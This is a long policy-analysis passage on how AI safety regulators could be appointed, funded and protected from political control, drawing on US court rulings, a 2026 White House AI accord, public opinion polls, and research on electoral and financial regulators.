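Nguyen and colleagues would therefore split the work among several organisations. Money from outside the industry would pay for standards that define a safe model. AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of public-interest work, such as the research organisation RAND, would evaluate the models. In a single agreement, each company would commit funds for several years and promise access to its models, including unreleased ones, so that it could not quietly withdraw either.

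A body like FINRA would have its own legal status and income, so it would resemble the independent model more closely than any existing AI body does. It would be independent of ministers, but the companies it tested would fund it.

### The White House accord and evaluators inside companies

While Congress debated these bills, the White House relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on AI safety. A few days later, Trump put Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of an AI task force (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (Deccan Chronicle 2026, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*). It adopted its charter in mid-October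 (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

The accord had no deadlines until the task force met the companies on 3 December. Each company agreed to set up an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. According to CFi.CN's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026), they also promised to publish a plan for technical safeguards by the same date and to have minimum internal controls in place by the end of January. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) adds that the companies set a January date for reviews by their boards.

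The Trump administration's AI accord creates no regulator, and each company hires its own auditor. A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty (Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). In early November the Associated Press reported that the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies' promises.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can insist on narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research,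 Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These evaluators probably see more of a company's daily work than the US government's centre does. But the AI companies agreed to this access and no law requires them to continue it, whereas a bank cannot send its examiners away.

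### Who appoints, pays, dismisses and blocks

The table compares the public bodies with the main American proposals.

| Body | Who appoints its head or members | Who pays | Who can dismiss them | Who can block its decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | The technology department | The department | The department | It makes no binding decisions, and developers can refuse access |
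| US centre (CAISSI) | The Commerce Department | Congress, through the department's budget | The department or the president | It makes no binding decisions, and developers can refuse access |
| EU AI Office | The European Commission | The EU budget | The Commission, under its staff rules | The commissioners and the EU's Court of Justice |
| National authorities under the EU AI Act | Usually the government | National budgets | Depends on national law | National courts |
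| Commerce Department office under the FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary; in Trahan's revision, the president with the Senate's consent | Congress, plus registration fees | The Commerce Secretary; in the revision, normally the president | The Commerce Secretary, over emergency orders, and the courts |
| Verification organisations under the FRONTIER Act | The developer chooses a licensed organisation | The developer | The developer; the Under Secretary can also revoke the licence | The developer can reject advice unless federal rules make it compulsory |
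| Hassabis's standards body | Undecided | AI companies | Undecided | A government supervisor, if it follows FINRA |
| Auditors under the White House accord | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer can ignore their findings |

Whether Congress could protect the head of a US office from dismissal by the president depends on recent Supreme Court rulings.

None of these bodies has members chosen by rival parties, as Mexico's electoral council did and the FEC does. The closest proposal is Baird's bipartisan commission, which would include congressional leaders, former officials, AI developers and independent experts. It would only advise Congress on what to create, starting with a report after six months.

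## Presidential removal power and the limits on independent US regulators

If Congress let the president dismiss members of an AI commission only for misconduct, the courts would probably refuse to enforce that limit. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that such a limit for the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, violates the Constitution. Dozens of other federal commissions have similar limits.

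### The dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter

The FTC has five seats, and one party may hold at most three. Commissioners serve seven-year terms, and the law let the president dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He cited none of these grounds and told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in a lower court, which relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a unanimous 1935 decision about an FTC commissioner whom President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed.

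In 1935 the justices upheld the FTC's protection because they thought its work resembled that of a legislature or a court. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority in 2026, rejected this view and overruled the decision. He reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to dismiss anyone who uses it for him. Roberts relied on the first Congress, which in 1789 accepted that the president could dismiss department heads, and on a 1926 ruling about a postmaster. He described three of the FTC's powers as executive: making binding rules, deciding cases against companies in its own hearings, and suing them for penalties.

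Roberts also argued that voters need to know whom to blame when a regulator fails, and that agencies independent of the president tend to depend more on Congress. Mexico's electoral institute is an example of this dependence on legislators, who repeatedly cut its budget.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent, which two other justices joined, pointed out that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had relied on the 1935 decision when they created independent agencies. She argued that these agencies' other safeguards depend on protection from dismissal. A limit on how many seats one party can hold has little effect if the president can dismiss every member from the other party, and by the time of the ruling the FTC had only two members. The agencies she listed as affected included the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, probably the closest existing model for an AI safety regulator. She also thought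 presidents already had enough influence, because they often choose the chair and can use the budget process to press for their policies.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but saw a danger in stopping there. Congress had given these agencies broad powers to make rules and judge cases on the understanding that the president would not control them, but now he does.

### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

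On the same day, the US Supreme Court voted 5–4 in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) to let Lisa Cook remain a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, while she challenged her dismissal. Trump had announced the dismissal in August 2025, citing an allegation of mortgage fraud. Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were the only justices in both majorities.

The immediate reason was procedural. The law lets the president dismiss a governor "for cause", but the majority held that Cook was first entitled to an explanation of the evidence and a chance to reply. Trump's social media post demanding her resignation was not enough. Lower courts still have to decide whether the allegation would justify dismissing her.

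The majority also upheld the protection itself, although the government had not challenged it. Roberts saw the Federal Reserve as the successor to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses had set up in 1791 and 1816 under directors whom the president did not control. He added that a central bank needs to both be and appear independent, because even a suspicion of political manipulation could damage it.

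The argument about appearances would apply well to an AI regulator, whose test results could move share prices and help one company against another. The historical argument would not, because no early Congress created a similar body. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that courts may look for early precedents when other officials claim protection from removal. Congress probably could not avoid the problem by making the Federal Reserve responsible for AI. In a footnote, Roberts declined to suggest that the Fed could take on regulatory powers remote from monetary policy.

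### Consequences for an AI commission

A commission that wrote binding safety rules, fined developers or took them to court would be using the powers that Roberts called executive, so the president could probably dismiss its members at will. Long terms would not prevent this, because without protection from dismissal, a fixed term only limits how long a member can serve.

Congress might still be able to protect a lower-ranking official from dismissal, such as a chief model tester whom a department head appointed. The Supreme Court has twice upheld limits on dismissal for some such officials and did not address those limits in *Slaughter*. But the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court's reasoning puts them in doubt.

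If the AI industry captured a US regulator, presidential control would let a new president replace its leaders on the first day. Thailand's elected governments, by contrast, could not remove election commissioners who worked against them. The disadvantage of presidential control is that policy becomes less stable. The law firm Paul Weiss expects more frequent policy changes, and an AI developer may spend years planning a model under rules that the next administration drops.

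### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Developers and opposition parties have a recent reason to fear a regulator that answers to the president. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not these two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for surveillance with AI.

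On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to comply. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

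The government argued on security grounds that the military cannot depend on software from a supplier it does not trust, especially when nobody can fully inspect how the software works. Hegseth said that no supplier should have a veto over the department. Anthropic accepted that the government makes military decisions, and no law obliges the Pentagon to buy Claude. At a hearing in May, two appeals court judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's lack of trust could justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

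Two courts then reached opposite conclusions about parallel designations under different laws. On 27 August 2026, in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them, and had denied it a fair process. The government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access models already in military use. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than comparable AI models, which left only the question of whether Anthropic could be trusted. The judge doubted that officials feared sabotage, because they had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply the military and had kept negotiating a contract after the ban. She rejected a separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

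On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's blog post *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department had "ample support" for finding a security risk. In April, when the same court refused to suspend the designation, it weighed the harm to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during an armed conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it was likely to agree.

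An independent AI commission would not have prevented this dispute, because the defence secretary answers to the president under any design. The case is still relevant to regulation because, under the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Secretary whom the president can dismiss could suspend a model's release. If the developer had criticised the president, it and the opposition would suspect revenge, even if the model was dangerous. If the developer was an ally and the Secretary did nothing, the opposition would suspect favouritism. The courts could correct some abuses, but judges who defer to the government on national security may also defer on AI safety.

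### Rules that Congress can still impose

Congress can still limit how a president uses a commission. The Congressional Research Service lists several methods, and each has a cost.

Senate confirmation, which Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would require, does not stop the president from dismissing a good official later.

A quorum rule stops a president from running a commission through one or two loyal members. After Trump dismissed the FTC's Democrats, the remaining Republicans could continue its work because the agency's rules let a majority of the members in office act. But a quorum rule also made the FEC's long paralysis possible, and a president who wanted less regulation could use one to stop a commission from acting by dismissing members and not nominating replacements.

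A supermajority rule has a similar effect. If an AI commission had five seats, with at most three for the president's party, and needed four votes to act, at least one member from outside that party would have to agree. The president could dismiss the other two members, but the remaining three could not act. If only three votes were needed, they could run the commission alone. The four-vote rule depends on the party limit, which a president could weaken by nominating independents who agree with him.

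Congress can also require a commission to publish its evidence, invite comments and give reasons, so that courts can overturn a careless or vindictive decision. The California judge found the Pentagon's designation unlawful partly because officials had skipped required steps. But these steps take time, and developers could replace a model before a consultation lasting several months had ended. An emergency exception would avoid the delay but restore much of the president's discretion.

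Finally, Congress can give the regulator narrower powers. Taking powers back later is difficult because, as Gorsuch noted, a president would probably veto the attempt, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Congress could instead put an expiry date in the original law, but useful rules might then lapse if the parties could not agree to renew them.

### A commission that only tests and advises

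The majority in *Slaughter* left room for an agency that exercises no executive power. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", and cited the Court's 1976 ruling on the FEC, which separated the power to sue from the power to investigate and inform. Congress could therefore probably protect the members of a body that tested AI models and published its findings from removal by the president. The limits of this exception are unclear, particularly if the body could demand access to an unreleased model. Punishing a company that refused would look like enforcement, so the body might have to rely on the Justice Department, which the president controls, to do it.

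Electoral law offers a way to give such a body more influence. Legislators write election laws that protect their own seats, and many scholars wanted a court or an independent regulator to overrule them. Drawing on bodies in Australia, Canada and Britain, Elmendorf (2005), in *Representation Reinforcement Through Advisory Commissions*, instead proposed a permanent advisory commission that would investigate problems and draft bills. The legislature would have to vote on each bill without amending it, or the commission could put the bill to a referendum where the law allowed one.

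The power to force a vote matters because legislators usually block an unwelcome reform by ignoring it or amending it until it does little. If forced to vote, they would have to reject it openly, and the commission's influence would depend on whether voters punished them for that. Elmendorf saw this as an advantage, because a commission that needs public support has reason to serve the public. If politicians captured the commission, voters could ignore its advice, whereas a captured regulator's decisions would still apply to them.

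An AI commission could test the leading models each year and send Congress a bill on the most serious weakness it found. The president could still veto the bill, and either house could change its own rules to avoid voting on it. The process would be too slow to stop a dangerous release. Elmendorf's reassurance about capture is also weaker for AI, because few outsiders could check the commission's claims about an unreleased model.

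Congress could instead place the testers in an agency of its own, like the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending. The president cannot dismiss that office's head on his own, but the head cannot enforce laws, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry them out. The ruling struck down a law that gave the head control over automatic budget cuts. Testers who worked for Congress would also depend on its majority for money. The president's power over such bodies is still in dispute. The Supreme Court has let Shira Perlmutter, who heads the Copyright Office in the Library of Congress, stay in her post while she contests her dismissal, but it has not decided whether the dismissal was lawful.

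### Private bodies and state regulators

The president does not appoint the directors of a private standards body like the one Hassabis proposed, so he cannot simply dismiss them. But a government agency would normally have to approve the body's rules, and he could dismiss that agency's leaders. Calling a body private also does not always protect it from presidential control. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down part of the protection against removal for members of the board that oversees company auditors, even though Congress had set up the board as a private corporation. A private standards body would also depend on the companies that funded it.

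The president has no power to dismiss state regulators. California or New York could give an AI commissioner a fixed term and strong protection from removal, as far as the state's own constitution allowed. But developers might then face different rules in each state, and state testers would usually have less money than federal ones and little access to classified information about threats. Congress can also override state law, as the FRONTIER Act would in part.

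Other constitutions allow national officials stronger protection from dismissal, as India's does for its chief election commissioner. EU legislators could give the heads of all national AI authorities the same protection that the heads of data protection authorities already have. Britain's Parliament could also protect the head of the AI Security Institute, though only by ordinary statute.

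## Party differences in public opinion on AI regulation

Most Democrats and most Republicans in the United States want more AI regulation than there is now. They disagree more about whether the federal government can regulate AI effectively, and the two parties swapped sides on that question after Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president.

### Support for rules

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,320 adults in June and July 2026 whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. In its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 80 per cent of Democrats and 58 per cent of Republicans answered "too little". Only 8 per cent of Democrats and 9 per cent of Republicans answered "too much". The parties differed mainly in how many people answered "about the right amount", with 31 per cent of Republicans and 12 per cent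 of Democrats doing so. Some of those Republicans may have been expressing approval of the president who set the policy.

Other pollsters have found the same pattern with different questions. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80 per cent of adults said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Support for more regulation rose from 60 per cent in December 2025 to 66 per cent in October 2026, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 about a formal review of AI models before their release, and the Star-Telegram published the answers by party.

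| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Want more regulation (Navigator Research) | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| Support a formal review before release (Star-Telegram) | 76% | 64% | 12 |
| Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly (Vigers and Lall) | 88% | 79% | 9 |

The gap between the parties is widest when the question invites a judgement on the current government and narrowest when it mentions only safety. Two of these pollsters have a stake in the results, since Navigator is aligned with the Democrats and the AI Policy Institute wants stricter law. Their questions can also favour regulation. In December, for example, Navigator described the purpose of more regulation as limiting AI's potential negative effects, which few people would oppose. But Gallup and Annenberg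 also found majorities for regulation in both parties. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (2026) reports that Republicans were more likely than other voters to oppose AI rules, but that more Republicans wanted rules than opposed them, even when the question warned that the United States might lose its lead to China.

Republicans and Democrats disagree more about what the rules should achieve. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research poll of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, in which 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. Similar shares of both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control, protect workers and promote innovation. Republicans cared more about competing with China, and Democrats more about harm to the environment.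 In May 2026, Fox News (2026) found that six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone.

People who agree that there should be "more regulation" may still disagree about a particular bill. Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted to keep, so one respondent may have had children's chatbots in mind and another biological weapons. Some researchers try to get firmer answers by briefing people first. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) told respondents about AI's expected economic benefits and about the concerns of developers, officials and workers' representatives. For *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026), Voice of the People surveyed more than 40,000 people on AI and 13 other topics, taking nearly all its policy questions from real bills or executive proposals. Majorities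 of both parties agreed on 106 policies across the 14 topics. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* describes a large survey in which voters in political battlegrounds strongly favoured a new federal AI agency and a government-designed safety test. Respondents in surveys like these do not hear their own party's leaders attack the idea, as voters would in a real campaign.

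### Confidence in the government as regulator

The best evidence on whether trust changed when the presidency did comes from two Pew Research Center surveys, one in August 2024 under Biden and one in February 2026 under Trump. Both asked, in identical words, how much confidence people had in the federal government to regulate AI effectively. The possible answers were a great deal, quite a bit, some, not too much, none or not sure. Pew asked a matching question about whether US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of each party, including independents who lean towards it, with not too much confidence or none.

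| Little or no confidence in | Party | August 2024 | February 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government to regulate AI effectively | Democrats | 54% | 74% | +20 |
| | Republicans | 70% | 61% | −9 |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Democrats | 59% | 65% | +6 |
| | Republicans | 60% | 53% | −7 |

The 2026 survey included 2,618 Democrats and 2,297 Republicans, with a margin of error of just over two points for each party (Pew Research Center, 2026). A 20-point change is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

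The answers about companies help separate opinions of the government from opinions of AI. Republicans' doubts about companies fell almost as much as their doubts about the government, so many of them may simply have warmed to AI. Democrats' doubts about the government grew more than three times as much as their doubts about companies, so most of their change probably reflects who was in office. This resembles the winner-loser gap in trust in elections. Two surveys cannot rule out other causes, since over the same period Republicans also gained control of the Senate and AI became far more capable and widely used.

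Most Democrats and most Republicans had little or no confidence in the government's regulation of AI even when their own party held the White House. This was true of more than half of Democrats in 2024 and 61 per cent of Republicans in 2026. Only 5 per cent of all adults in 2026 had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence. A new president can change which party is more sceptical without making either party trusting.

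Two months into Trump's term, Democrats had already become the party more sceptical of US regulation of AI. In March 2025, 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 54 per cent of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). Trust in the United States was much higher than in February 2026, but the 2025 question asked about "the U.S." instead of the US government. It also asked about the EU and China, and Americans may rate the United States more favourably when comparing the three.

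The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life also rose, from 31 per cent in 2021 to 51 per cent in June 2025, while the Republican share fell nine points from 2023, to 50 per cent. In an Axios Harris poll reported by The Washington Times (2026), 44 per cent of Republicans and 35 per cent of Democrats had become more positive about AI in the past year.

### Who should write the rules and test the models

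Gallup asked separately who should make AI rules and who should test AI systems before release, and respondents could choose more than one answer. For making rules, 54 per cent chose the US government, 53 per cent chose companies working together, and 16 per cent chose letting each company write its own. For testing, 72 per cent chose independent experts, 48 per cent the government and 37 per cent each company. More respondents chose the government for making rules than for testing, although the existing British and American AI bodies mainly do testing.

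Navigator Research found in October 2026 that Americans most trusted independent experts outside government and industry to regulate AI. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89 per cent of 1,690 adults supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release. Only 9 per cent thought industry-drafted rules were mainly meant to protect the public, while 43 per cent thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies.

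The phrase "independent experts" is appealing but can describe very different people. Someone who told Gallup that independent experts should test AI might not accept the FRONTIER Act's verification organisations, which developers would choose and pay. Respondents may also have been rejecting politicians and companies more than endorsing any real group of experts. Gallup published its testing figures for the public as a whole, so they do not show whether Democrats and Republicans would trust the same testers.

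Poll answers about which public authority should take charge depend heavily on the options offered. When Fox News gave registered voters a list in December 2025, 28 per cent chose the tech industry, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Two or three months later, Annenberg asked only whether the federal government or the states should lead, and 52 per cent chose the federal government, 15 per cent chose the states and 33 per cent were unsure. The states were the choice of 15 per cent in each party. Democrats were somewhat more likely than Republicans to choose the federal government, by 57 to 47 per cent, even though Trump headed it, and more Republicans than Democrats were unsure.

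### AI in the 2026 midterms

AI was seldom the main reason for a vote. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy. Some voters worried about jobs or electricity bills might have had AI partly in mind, but the answers cannot show how many did.

The most visible AI issue was data centre construction, which had become prominent in major races by October, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Between the two Annenberg surveys of 2026, opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49 to 61 per cent overall, from 39 to 54 per cent among Republicans and from 57 to 69 per cent among Democrats. These figures are weak evidence about support for an AI regulator, because people can oppose a data centre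 over noise, water use or power prices and have no view on who should test AI models.

Neither party had a clear advantage on AI before the election. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21 per cent the Republicans, and 39 per cent neither. Only about half of each party's supporters preferred their own party. Yet in April Fox News (2026) had found that 51 per cent of voters chose the Democrats and 46 per cent the Republicans, leaving only about 3 per cent who chose neither. Among Republicans, 84 per cent backed their own party. Many people without a firm opinion on AI probably fall back on party loyalty when they have to choose, as they must in an election or a vote in Congress.

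Ortutay and Sanders report that 67 per cent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Most voters thought neither his administration nor Congress took the risks of AI seriously enough, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). Democrats then won both houses, but so few voters ranked AI as their top issue that the victory is weak evidence of support for any particular AI law.

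The campaign money also supported both parties. Leading the Future, which AI investors and executives fund to resist strict regulation, and Public First, which supports stronger safeguards, each set up one group to back Democrats and another to back Republicans.

### Where elected politicians split

The sharpest disagreements over whether federal law should override state AI laws have been among Republicans. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have used federal funding to discourage states from regulating AI. Republican Senator Ted Cruz had championed the proposal, and Republican governors had campaigned against it. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The two main House proposals of 2026 each have sponsors from both parties, but the FRONTIER Act would override many state rules and the SAFE AI Act would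 keep them. Half of Annenberg's respondents wanted the federal government to lead, but such voters might still want their states to be able to add their own rules.

Republicans also disagree about licensing. In 2023 Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal proposed that an independent body license the developers of the most advanced models. Cruz's 2025 bill would instead let AI companies apply for exemptions from federal rules. The FRONTIER Act falls between the two proposals because it would license auditors but not developers.

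Both House proposals include emergency powers to stop a dangerous model, and 80 per cent of Verasight's respondents wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky system. It is harder to agree on who should hold that power. A Democrat who supports federal authority may not want Trump's Commerce Secretary to use it, as the FRONTIER Act would allow, and a Republican may feel the same under a Democratic president.

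### Canada's dispute over a ministerial regulator

Canada's parties argued more directly about who should control an AI regulator. In 2022 Justin Trudeau's Liberal government proposed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of a larger privacy bill. The innovation minister would have enforced it, with help from an AI and data commissioner whom the minister would choose from the department's senior officials. The same minister was responsible for promoting the AI industry.

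Conservative MPs objected that the bill left its most important terms for the government to define later, including which systems counted as "high-impact". Many experts who testified before the parliamentary committee wanted a regulator independent of the minister. The government offered amendments in 2023, but the bill lapsed in January 2025 when Parliament was prorogued, which ends unfinished bills. Trudeau's successor, Mark Carney, then appointed an AI minister, Evan Solomon, who favoured lighter regulation than his own party had proposed three years earlier.

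In Canada, the Conservatives warned about excessive ministerial power, while in the United States Democrats now have the stronger reason to do so. In both countries the complaint came from the party out of government, which suggests that concern about a regulator's independence depends partly on who would appoint the regulator. The Liberals' change of course also shows that a party can change its position on AI rules quickly while in office.

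### The missing experiment

No published survey experiment appears to have varied who appoints or funds an AI regulator. Existing polls ask whether people trust "the government" or "independent experts" without specifying these details. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters choosing between policies preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative, but their choices do not show whose decisions they would accept.

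Researchers could run an experiment that describes the same regulator to everyone but randomly varies who chose its head and who funded it. Respondents would read that the president appointed the head, that both parties agreed on the choice, or that a panel of scientists made it. Half of each group would read that Congress funded the regulator, and half that AI companies did. All would then read that it had blocked a new model and say whether they thought the decision was fair. The experiment would need about 2,400 people, half Democrats and half Republicans, which is only slightly more than the AP-NORC sample. That would be enough to detect a difference of ten percentage points between two methods of appointment within each party.

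## Which lessons from elections apply to AI regulators

Elections have dates and written rules known in advance, results that officials can recount, and rival parties that send observers to polling stations. A regulator that tests frontier AI models has few of these advantages, so findings about electoral commissions that depend on them may not hold for it. Findings about what happens when politicians appoint people whose decisions they have a stake in are more likely to hold, because both kinds of body face this problem.

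### How testing a model differs from counting votes

A vote count has a correct answer, even if officials fail to find it, but there is no agreed way to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Nguyen and colleagues point out that models soon get almost perfect scores on standard tests, which then no longer show how the models differ. Testers often don't report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate can go out of date when the developer changes the model.

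Two honest experts could read the same AI test results differently, and a developer could blame an unwelcome result on the test. Mexico's councillors mostly voted like the parties that had nominated them, even though they were applying a detailed electoral law. Members of an AI body would have vaguer rules and more room for their own opinions, so who chose them would probably matter at least as much. Setting the pass mark before the test would help. Thailand's commission chose its formula for sharing out seats after the 2019 vote, and a regulator that set its pass mark after seeing a model's score would invite the same suspicion that it had picked the rule to get the result it wanted.

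Much of what an AI regulator learns also has to stay secret. Party agents can watch a vote count, but tests of how a model might help someone make a biological weapon cannot be open to the public. Nguyen and colleagues expect the findings of such tests to become national security information, and expect foreign spies to target any organization that sees every leading company's unreleased models. They propose publishing ratings, giving the company fuller findings, and sharing classified details only with officials who have security clearance.

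Secrecy would also make it harder for courts, journalists and civic groups to compensate when an AI regulator is captured, as they sometimes do when an electoral commission is. The regulator could still publish its methods, its ratings and each member's vote without revealing anything dangerous. A legislative committee with cleared members from rival parties could examine the rest, much as party agents observe a vote count.

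An electoral commission, unlike an AI regulator, knows years ahead when most of its work will come. Kenya's electoral commission had no commissioners for more than two years, which delayed by-elections, but the gap fell between general elections. Developers can release a model in any month, so an AI regulator without members would soon miss something important. The FEC is a closer comparison than a commission that runs elections because it receives complaints all year. But the FEC can still deal with a campaign violation a year late, whereas an AI regulator that is a year late can no longer test a model before release.

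Mutual policing also depends on rival parties wanting opposite things. If a commission favours one party, the other loses and complains. AI companies compete for customers, but they would all gain from easier tests. A company might complain if the regulator went easy on a competitor, but none would complain if it went easy on everyone, and the public, which would bear the risk, might never find out. Giving each company a seat on the regulator's board would therefore not reproduce the mutual policing on Mexico's council.

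Members chosen by rival political parties would have good reason to watch for political abuse, such as a minister using safety rules against a company that had criticised the government. They would have less reason to watch for favours to the industry as a whole, because the industry gives money to both sides.

### Evidence from regulators of other industries

Regulators of energy, medicines and financial markets provide a check on the electoral findings because, as AI regulators would, they make decisions that cost companies money. In *Shall the law set them free?*, Hanretty and Koop (2012) studied 87 of these agencies in 17 Western European countries. They could not observe political pressure directly, so they looked at the careers of 321 chief executives. They rated an agency as less independent in practice if its heads often left within six months of a change of government or generally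 did not stay long. In Greece, for example, the government that took office after the March 2004 election replaced the whole board of the financial markets regulator.

Agencies with stronger legal protection, such as fixed terms and limits on dismissal, were somewhat more independent in practice. An increase of one standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the average) in legal protection raised actual independence by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The strength of a country's rule of law had more than twice that effect. The Greek regulator would have needed both one of the strongest statutes in the sample and rule of law as strong as Norway's to become more independent than its German counterpart.

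Hanretty and Koop found that legal protection had an effect on actual independence only after they controlled for the rule of law and other national differences. The simple correlation was 0.03, about as weak as the 0.08 that Langford and colleagues found for electoral bodies. As with electoral bodies, the governments that people trust least may have written the strongest statutes. The result is also somewhat fragile. When Hanretty and Koop counted departures within nine or twelve months instead of six, the effect narrowly missed even a loose standard of significance.

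In *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*, Ennser-Jedenastik (2016) found that people appointed to top posts in agencies with more legal protection from politicians were more likely to have ties to a governing party, for example as a former minister or candidate. The study covers about 700 appointments in more than 100 Western European agencies between 1996 and 2013. In the fifth of agencies with the least protection, 14 per cent of appointees had such ties, compared with 35 per cent in the fifth with the most. With controls for country, agency size and other factors, the estimated probability rose from 3 per cent at the least protected end of the scale to 26 per cent at the most protected end. The odds were almost three times as high for the head of an agency as for other top posts. Ennser-Jedenastik's explanation is that politicians who cannot give an agency orders choose people who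 already agree with them.

The two studies are compatible. A government that cannot easily remove an agency's head has more reason to appoint an ally, and an ally who serves a full term looks independent on Hanretty and Koop's measure. Their index of legal protection leaves out who makes the appointment, because that item did not fit with the others. Thailand's election commissioners are an extreme case of partisan appointees in secure posts. Protecting an AI regulator's members from dismissal is therefore risky if one party controls the appointments.

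Party ties do not prove that an appointee regulated badly, and how common they are depends greatly on national custom. Half of the appointees in Austria had ties to a governing party, while none in Denmark or Finland did.

*Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making* (2016) uses ratings based partly on expert opinion to compare the quality of competition authorities' work in 30 members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Authorities with more legal independence, more staff and wider powers received higher ratings. Formal duties to report to politicians did not improve the ratings.

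Fraccaroli, Sowerbutts and Whitworth (2025) measured the legal independence of bank supervisors in 98 countries and examined more than 2,500 banks in 69 countries. The World Bank's *Does the political independence of banking regulators and supervisors improve financial stability?* reports that banks had fewer bad loans where supervisors were more independent. The study used statistical methods meant to rule out reverse causation, which few electoral studies could do. But independence could do harm where supervisors were very powerful, possibly because the banks had captured them.

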